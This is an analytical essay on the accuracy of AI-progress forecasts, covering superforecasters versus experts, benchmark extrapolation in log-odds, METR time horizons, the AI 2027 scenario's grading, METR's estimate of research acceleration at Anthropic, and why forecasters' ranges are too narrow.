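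| Measure | Panel's forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Most were below Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems) | All three groups averaged well below Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon | Most said 3 hours by end of 2026 | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
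| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most said 4% by end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
| Yearly rate of AI revenue | Superforecasters said $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | $225 billion for frontier developers by end of 2026 | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were the only group to overestimate it overall, and they did so slightly.

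Todd chose these questions himself and graded everyone's forecasts, including his own. He also published before the end of 2026, when most of the forecasts fall due. Because the record score on a benchmark can only rise, a forecast for December could already have proved too low by October, but not yet too high. This inflates the share of forecasts that look too slow, but it does not explain the largest misses. On LiveCodeBench Pro, for example, the score reached more than twice Todd's figure a year before his deadline.

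Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Another group's forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were about right on average, so forecasters do not always underestimate them. Todd thinks his revenue forecast may turn out too high, but he expects the result to fall within his range.

The panel's forecast on the Millennium Prize Problems looks worse for 2030 than for 2040. According to Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, experts gave AI a 60% chance of success by 2040 but only 20% by 2030. If the Navier–Stokes solution proves correct, the 2030 forecast has a Brier score of 0.64, four times the score for 2040.

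The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes few differences between superforecasters and experts on the panel, though experts tended to expect more progress where the two groups disagreed. Both groups expected much less progress than occurred on the measures Todd chose, and that shared error was larger than any advantage the experts had.

### Why superforecasters expected less

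Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about elections, prices and protests, usually over a year or two. On such questions, it often works well to start from the base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before, and to expect little change. This habit would explain why they underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. It also fits their forecasts of human extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where a long record exists. They and the experts gave almost the same probability, about 0.004% by 2100. They disagreed much more about AI, which has no comparable record.

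But a forecaster who relies on the past can still predict change by treating the speed of recent progress as the base rate. That requires knowing the recent trend, and superforecasters may have known less about it than AI experts did. The experts' higher probabilities in 2022 support this explanation, as does Steinhardt's improvement after he saw the first results.

The evidence from LEAP is less favourable to this explanation. If knowledge of AI were the main cause, computer scientists should have expected faster progress than economists, but the Institute found no systematic differences between the professions on its panel. Todd knew the trend well and still forecast too little progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also did not appreciate that, when progress is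 steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Because of this, he would have expected too little progress after a small early gain even if he had known the latest scores.

Superforecasters may also give low probabilities to outcomes that sound strange. Experts' probabilities were about two to four times as high as superforecasters' on the four resolved AI questions, about eight times as high for extinction caused by AI, and roughly ten times as high for a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15% (25% against 2% or 3%). The gap widens as the outcomes become more extraordinary, but the most extraordinary ones have not resolved, so the superforecasters' caution about them may turn out to be correct. Strangeness also cannot explain why superforecasters underestimated scores on school mathematics problems and multiple-choice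 exams.

Some forecasters went wrong by treating a current weakness of AI as a lasting limit. Robert de Neufville, who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, which he now thinks was probably true at the time. But he also suspected that language models were the wrong tool for forecasting, because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. He abandons that suspicion in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), since AI had by then solved important open problems in mathematics and held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition. Todd made a similar mistake because he doubted that AI could have new mathematical ideas.

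Superforecasters expected advanced AI later than experts did in 2022, but not in 2026. In 2022 the superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. In spring 2026 LEAP asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it happens this century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. The two surveys defined advanced AI differently, so these dates do not measure how far either group's forecasts moved.

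## Extrapolating trends

Individual participants in the 2022 tournament did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. Using such a rule still takes judgement. The forecaster has to choose what to measure, what scale to plot it on, where the trend starts and how long a period to fit, and decide whether the rate will hold, so two people can extend the same record of scores and reach very different forecasts.

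### Percentages and log-odds

On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% to 40.7% in 2025. Adding another 38.7 points each year gives 79% at the end of 2026 and an impossible 118% at the end of 2027. Extrapolating in percentage points is misleading well before the score reaches 100%, because the same modest improvement in an AI's ability adds many points in the middle of the range but only a few when the AI can solve almost none of the problems or almost all of them.

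Forecasters can avoid this by extending the log-odds of the score. If *p* is the score as a fraction, the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, 88% has 2 and 95% has 3, so each step gains fewer points and the score never reaches 100%. The scale fits a standard model of testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability *a* and the question's difficulty *d*:

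ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

If ability grows by a constant amount each year, so do the log-odds of a correct answer, though this is only approximately true for a score averaged over questions of mixed difficulty. At low scores, log-odds behave almost like an ordinary logarithm, so Todd was right to treat doublings there as roughly equal steps. Going from 45% to 90% also doubles the score, but in log-odds it is about three times as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

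Equal increases in log-odds do not necessarily correspond to equal increases in any other quantity. The essay *General capability* argues that every scale for AI ability has this problem. For instance, a scale based on the chance of outscoring a rival has no clear meaning outside such contests.

On FrontierMath, a rise from 2% to 40.7% is a gain of 3.52 in log-odds, from −3.89 to −0.38. Repeating that gain in 2026 would bring the log-odds to 3.14 by the end of the year, a score of 96%. But OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 24% in December 2024. Measured from that score, the gain in 2025 was only 0.78, and repeating it would give 60% at the end of 2026. The actual score had reached 94% by September 2026, above even the faster extrapolation, which would have given about 91% by the end of that month.

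The faster extrapolation came closer, but that doesn't prove 2% was the right starting point. Starting there counts o3's jump as 2025 progress, although it came just before the year began. The best argument for ignoring the 24% is that it came from a different test. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, ran o3 itself on 180 problems, possibly with more computing power, whereas Epoch AI, the research group that maintains FrontierMath, used 290, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. If the 24% was sound, the slower extrapolation failed because progress in 2026 was much faster than in 2025.

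The test also changed on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Of the 300 problems in the main set, Epoch corrected 123 and removed five. The 94% score came after the update, so it is probably for the corrected problems, while the 40.7% score is for the old ones. An AI that solves a faulty problem as written can still be marked wrong if the official answer is for the problem its author intended.

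Some of the apparent progress in 2026 may have come from fixing the test. If no AI could have scored on any of the 128 faulty problems, a score of 40.7% on the old main set would have meant 71% on the sound problems, and the rise to 94% would be about 60% as large in log-odds as it appears. The real effect is probably smaller, because an AI could still score on some of the faulty problems.

To judge whether a rate of progress will hold, a forecaster can set aside the latest data, fit several curves to the rest and check which one best predicts the data set aside. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* applies this method to four measures of AI ability. Three show strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A trend fitted to many years would mix the slower period with the faster one. Forecasters can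 use the method to find the curve that would have worked best so far, but not to predict when the pace will next change.

### The 2025 survey

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast several measures of AI for the end of 2025. The 421 respondents mostly came through its newsletter and its posts on X. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. They expected fast progress, and half thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The table gives the median forecast for each measure.

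| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55.0%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
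| FrontierMath | 2.0%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right on average, but they were too low for Cybench and somewhat too high for SWE-bench Verified. The error on OSWorld was nearly twice the error on SWE-bench Verified in percentage points, but about the same in log-odds (0.57 and 0.55). Cybench had the largest log-odds error, at 1.03.

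Forecasters who overestimated SWE-bench scores had reasonable arguments, since developers were working hard to raise their scores and scores often climb quickly through the middle of a benchmark's range. But some of the problems may be unsolvable as written. Epoch estimates that 5 to 10% of them contain errors, and the models it had tested had together solved only 87%. If the true ceiling is around 90%, extrapolating log-odds measured against 100% will overestimate scores near that ceiling.

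The rate also differed between benchmarks. In 2025 the best scores on Cybench and OSWorld each rose by about 2.1 in log-odds, while the best score on SWE-bench rose by only 0.5, measured from o3's score. A forecaster therefore can't apply the rate from one benchmark to another, even though the same few companies built the models that set most of the records.

On Cybench, some respondents apparently did not use the existing trend and reasoned from how hard the tasks looked. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores because the scores might attract scrutiny.

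The revenue forecast was too low partly because it started from an outdated figure. The survey's figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year the three companies were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the outdated figure. Applying the same multiple to the correct figure would have given about $22 billion and removed some 40% of the error. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold, when many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

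Adding the companies' revenues together hid part of that growth. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that OpenAI's revenue grows three to four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times. Extending each company's trend separately from the end of 2024, at 3.5 and 10 times a year, gives $28 billion for the end of 2025, close to the actual total for all three companies. Even if each company grows at a steady rate, their combined growth speeds up as the faster-growing one becomes a larger share of the total. Todd finds that total revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. He worked out these rates afterward, though, and a tenfold yearly rate would have been hard to trust in December 2024.

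Respondents expected public concern to rise about fivefold, but it rose by about half. A few forecast more than 5% because they thought job losses or safety fears would alarm the public. Epoch suspects many respondents just picked a round number such as 1% or 2%.

Forecasts about danger were mixed. The survey asked whether OpenAI's ratings of its models' risks would go up in three areas. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, but three questions are too few to conclude much from.

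People who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think HLMI is far off, because high scores may not mean that AI can do most real work.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon isn't capped at 100%, because tasks can always get longer. To calculate it, METR assumes that an AI's log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs for the task. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds reach zero.

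Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who had come third in the 2025 survey, used this measure for a forecast on 14 January 2026, which she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the longest would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because the recent pace might have been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

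Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, decided her forecast had been much too low. She now guessed the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

Most of this change came from assuming a faster doubling rate, not from the new starting point. At two doublings a year, a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to about 38 hours by December, just below her original 80th percentile. To pass 100 hours by then, it would have to double about every three months. It seemed to double in two months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and ten more months at that pace would bring it to nearly 400 hours. But that pace is estimated from only two models, and the second measurement was very uncertain.

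The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the low end, the new model barely improved on the old one, and at the high end it had already passed Cotra's 80th percentile for December. METR can bracket a system's ability only if the system fails some tasks and solves others, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact. The benchmark was near saturation, the point at which scores are too close to the ceiling to distinguish one system from another.

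Cotra also relied on evidence besides the 12-hour figure. Of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Given very precise instructions, AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take one person weeks or months. These results are good evidence that her median was too low, but weaker evidence for any particular higher number.

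The trend is better established than the position of any one model on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allows for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error would multiply every horizon by the same number, which leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler could not test for one. It could arise if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

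Some doublings can also be harder than others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth early in the chart came from AI systems progressing through this easier range.

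A separate problem is how to interpret a time horizon outside the test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. AI continued to improve exponentially on some tasks with checkable answers but remained weaker on those that need judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

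Data from inside the companies give far shorter time horizons than trend extrapolations do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with a trend-based estimate that AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time by September 2026. Naam puts that estimate at 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies figures of about 12 and nine minutes. Part of the gap may come from the 80% standard. If a fifth of real tasks fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing information, no AI can meet that standard at any length. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did, which a fixed share of impossible tasks does not easily explain.

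### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, combined many trends into one story. In it, AI takes over coding and then AI research, and by the end of 2027 it reaches superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's. The story includes dated figures for benchmarks, revenue and computing power, so readers can compare it with events as those dates pass.

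Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They measured the pace of real progress relative to the scenario, so if the scenario reached some level in six months and the world took 12 months, the pace was 50%. Overall, the measurable predictions came true at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, further data had raised that to about 75%. The result depends on the averaging method. In the first grading, counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category.

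The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. *AI 2027* predicted that the best SWE-bench score would be 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, a valuation OpenAI reached in October. Revenue grew faster than predicted. OpenAI's reached a yearly rate of about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. Todd notes that Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with the $38 billion predicted for the largest company.

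Measured by METR's 80% time horizon, AI progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published curve, which contained an error.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of spanning 2027. At 75%, it would run from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

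The year in the title of AI 2027 was the authors' most likely year, not their median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that an event happens in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 40% in later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. Even if these probabilities were right, there would be a 75% chance that the event didn't happen in 2027. So if AI does not take over research in 2027, that alone will not show that the authors' probabilities were bad.

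Their medians moved later during 2025. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the story came out and around 2030 by that November. Early in 2026, his median for fully automated coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Three members of the AI Futures Project also took part in the 2025 survey under their own names and finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that each did worst on a benchmark where progress was slower than he had expected.

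### Faster progress at Anthropic

In November 2026 the authors moved their dates much earlier, mainly because of one estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining internal data, and then published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic has an internal version, AECI. METR fitted one line to the scores from March 2024 to October 2025 and a steeper one to those since. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the second slope is 1.9 times the first, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses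 gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the ratio was 1.4. METR's overall estimate was "around twice", and it wrote that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

METR then guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. Readers cannot check the guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

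In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation: Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. The best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but almost all of that change came from OpenAI. Scores for Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, and then by about the same amount.

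The two explanations fit the same chart but lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic was catching up on a training method, its progress should continue along the new, steeper line, but if AI is doing more and more of the research, the line should keep getting steeper. The published scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. METR had evidence that outsiders do not, which is a reason to give its guess some weight.

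More than one trend shape fits the published scores. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and this also matched the data quite well. A jump does not repeat every year, so a forecaster who treats it as part of the slope will overestimate future progress.

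In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's report to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (METR's figure was 1.9, and counting only 80% of the extra 0.9 gives about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, they had published forecasts in which even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

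They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They compared several extrapolations.

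| What they extended | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

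The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent. Several depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report about their own work. If those figures are too high, all the dates based on them will be too early.

The last row treats 1.7 as known, but it is uncertain. At the low end of the range that would not surprise METR, total progress would be 1.3 times as fast and the part due to AI about 1.2 times. Lifland and colleagues also use 1.2 as a figure for May 2026, so the speed-up from AI would not have increased in six months. When a model gives an uncertain observation less than a 4% chance, that is some reason to doubt the observation as well as the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model and reached no firm conclusion, but they think errors in their rapid analysis are very unlikely to undermine its main result.

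### When the inputs decide the answer

Other forecasts start from the computing power and research labour that progress requires. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the company's overall rate of progress. Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must supply all the increase. If methods used to supply half of progress, they must now improve three times as fast; if they supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

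Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling that rate would then take four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to perhaps ten times because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12 times.

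The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance, so the agreement between ten and 12 is less impressive than it looks. If labour's exponent is 0.7 instead of 0.5, making methods improve two to three times as fast takes only 2.7 to 4.8 times the labour. If it is 0.3, it takes ten to 39 times the labour. Cotra herself calls the figure very uncertain.

Her earlier work on "biological anchors", a draft report from 2020, had the same difficulty on a much larger scale. It used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy, and then estimated when someone could afford that much. One anchor was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 30 years, that is 10²⁴ operations. Another was all the computation done by animal nervous systems during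 evolution, around 10⁴¹ operations.

If affordable computing power grew tenfold every two years, those two anchors would give dates 34 years apart. Cotra spread her probability over these and several intermediate anchors, so her date depended mostly on how much weight she gave each one. In 2020 her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

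## Why stated ranges are too narrow

Cotra could not tell which biological anchor was right, so she spread her probability over several. Many people who forecast AI give much narrower ranges. In November 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher in computer security and machine learning, asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 (*You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini 2024). Readers answered half of the questions with a probability and the other half with a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

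In one question, Carlini (2025) asked readers for a range for the share of other contestants that the best off-the-shelf AI would beat in a well-known programming contest. Readers could have answered "0 to 100%" and been certain to be right, but their ranges were so narrow and scattered that no outcome could fall inside more than half of them. Carlini could therefore call his readers overconfident before anyone knew the result. Whether they expected progress too early or too late depends on the result.

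Carlini saw overconfidence on every question. This is stronger evidence than a single example, because well-calibrated people can all miss the same question if they do better on others. A few readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. He preferred someone else's range of $2 billion to $20 trillion. Many ranges for unemployment left out 4%, which would have meant almost no change.

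Out-of-date information explains some of this. On the programming question, some readers set their upper limit below 50%, a level that Carlini thinks OpenAI's o1 model had probably passed before they answered. Not having followed the news excuses a low estimate, but it should have led these readers to give wider ranges because they had more reason to be unsure.

Carlini promised to email participants a reminder of their answers every January from 2026 to 2030, and hoped to start resolving questions in 2026. He does not appear to have published any grades yet.

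### How much wider they should be

If a forecaster's 90% ranges contain the true value only half the time, they are really 50% ranges. When errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the middle and a 50% range extends 0.674, so the forecaster's ranges should be 1.645/0.674, or about 2.4, times as wide. If they contained the true value only 40% of the time, the factor would be 3.1.

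This correction can go wrong in several ways. For example, if a forecaster gives 2030 to 2040 for a milestone that has not yet happened, widening that range 2.4 times around its middle gives about 2023 to 2047, which begins in the past. Widening the waiting time on a logarithmic scale makes more sense. Counted from the start of 2027, the original range is three to 13 years, and the widened one is about one to 37 years, or 2028 to 2064. Ranges for benchmark scores should similarly be widened in log-odds.

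Widening the ranges is also the wrong way to correct forecasts that are consistently too early or too late. Ranges of the right width would still miss half the time if their middles were always too late by half that width. The events they missed would all come before the ranges began, so the forecaster should move the ranges earlier. The researchers who answered the 2022 survey needed to move theirs somewhat earlier, because the milestones that fell outside their ranges had all come early.

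Errors also do not always follow a normal distribution. Technology forecasts are sometimes wildly wrong, and ranges need more widening when large errors are more likely than a normal distribution implies. Under Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard choice for such data, the factor is 3.1 instead of 2.4.

Finally, a group's hit rate may combine careful people with careless ones. The reader who allowed for $2 billion to $20 trillion doesn't need a range 2.4 times as wide, and for someone who was sure of $300 billion to $500 billion, 2.4 times may be too little. The factor therefore can't be taken directly from Carlini's example. The "half" in that example was also the largest share that could be right, not a measured hit rate.

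### Where the overconfidence comes from

One cause is that people settle on a single story about the future and give the range of outcomes within it. Suppose a forecaster thinks two stories are equally likely. In one, AI keeps speeding up and a milestone arrives between 2028 and 2031, with 90% confidence. In the other, progress stalls and it arrives between 2040 and 2060, also with 90% confidence. If the forecaster considers only the fast story when answering and says 2028 to 2031, that range has a 45% chance of being right, while a range of 2028 to 2060 has a 95% chance.

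Carlini's readers often explained their answers with a single scenario. Some expected the technology to become a cheap commodity, and others thought AI would have taken over by 2030, making the companies worthless. Readers were nearly certain that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would still dominate in 2027, and highly confident that it would no longer do so in 2030. On the cost of training a model, by contrast, people who could imagine a run costing tens of billions of dollars gave wide ranges, while those who were sure it would stay below a billion gave narrow ones.

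*My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) argues for keeping two opposite possibilities in mind. Within five years, AI might do most intellectual work better than human experts, or it might improve only in ordinary ways. The essay uses the American space programme to warn against trusting a trend. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in the three years after 1958 and fourfold in the next four, and people walked on the Moon in 1969. Someone extending that trend in the mid-1960s could reasonably have expected a lunar base, but the funding share soon halved and never recovered.

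Carlini had made the opposite mistake himself. Until about 2021 he thought language models were toys, because he was fairly sure that training them to predict the next word could not produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. The evidence he gave in March 2025 for a possible plateau, including the disappointing GPT-4.5, also looks weak now, given how fast progress was in 2026. His wide range was still not a mistake, because it included the fast outcome.

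Stated ranges are also too narrow because forecasters treat the range a model produces as if it covered the possibility that the model is wrong. Suppose three methods give central dates of 2028, 2031 and 2037, each with a standard deviation of two years. Someone who trusts only one method would give a 90% range of about three years either side of its central date. Someone who weights all three equally has to add the variance between the central dates, which is 14, to the variance within each method, which is 4. The combined standard deviation is 4.2 years, so the 90% range extends about seven years either side.

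For the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), each author assigned weights to three ways of forecasting when AI will automate coding, including one based on revenue and one based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Even so, the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic later that year. Averaging over a team's models can't account for errors that nobody on the team has thought of.

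Outsiders could find some of these faults, but few try. Sarma and colleagues point out that one team or person usually produces each influential model, and that independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. Such checks might catch errors like the one in the time-horizon curve published with *AI 2027*.

A third cause is late feedback. A weather forecaster who says 90% too often finds out within weeks, but a person who gave Carlini a range for 2030 has to wait years, and a forecast of AGI may not resolve in the forecaster's lifetime. Vague claims, such as Carlini's example that AI "can never reason", never resolve. Carlini also thinks people forget what they used to consider impossible, so they may learn little even from a clear failure unless they wrote the forecast down.

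A few results can reveal severe overconfidence if the questions are independent. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives ten 90% ranges should miss about one, and the chance of missing five or more is one in 600. A forecaster whose 90% ranges contain the answer only half the time has a better than even chance of missing that many. But questions about AI are rarely independent of each other, and nor are the forecasters who answer them.

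### A hundred forecasters who count as two

How much averaging helps depends on *r*, the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each has an error variance of σ², the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

With independent errors, *r* is zero and the variance is σ²/*n*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent forecasters who would do as well:

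effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 100 forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.5, the effective number is 100/50.5, or about two. Adding more people barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.1, the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey would count as only about ten independent forecasters. The thin band around that survey's average curve would then greatly understate the uncertainty about when HLMI will arrive.

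Economists' forecasts give an idea of how large *r* can be. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) examined professional forecasts of American economic growth from the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators, covering 1976 to 1995. The average forecast beat all but one of the 38 firms with long records, but its typical error was only 22% below the average firm's. Squaring 0.78 gives 0.61, so pooling removed only about 39% of the variance. With several dozen forecasters, that implies that *r* is near 0.6 and the effective number is about 1.6.

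This figure is rough because the formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate, and it doesn't show that the economists copied one another. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, note that unforeseeable events after the forecasts are submitted will push everyone's errors in the same direction.

The correlation among AI forecasters is unknown, but there are reasons to expect it to be high. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives. Respondents to AI Digest's 2025 survey also had much in common. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as junior, with fairly short timelines and high estimates of AI risk. Prieto found that 100 participants forecast no better than 25, which is what a high correlation would produce. With a correlation of 0.5, going from 25 people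 to 100 raises the effective number of independent forecasters only from 1.92 to 1.98.

Shared error also makes agreement misleading. The variance among forecasts measures only the part of the error that forecasters do not share, σ²(1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the forecasts is about 71% of the typical forecaster's error, and at 0.9 it is 32%. Anyone who uses this spread to measure uncertainty will give too narrow a range, especially when all the forecasters have relied on the same mistaken assumption.

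### When many questions fail together

The same formula applies to one forecaster answering many questions. Twenty forecasts whose errors correlate at 0.5 provide about as much information about the forecaster's average bias as two independent forecasts. Errors in forecasts of AI benchmark scores for the same year are likely to be correlated because one advance in training can raise many scores at once.

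*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews forecasts made that January, several of which had already proved too slow. In July, several AI systems got perfect scores at the mathematics olympiad, a year after every system had failed its hardest problem. Within a couple of months, AI agents had also found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics. A forecaster could have missed all of these results through a single mistake, underestimating how quickly AI would improve at mathematical reasoning.

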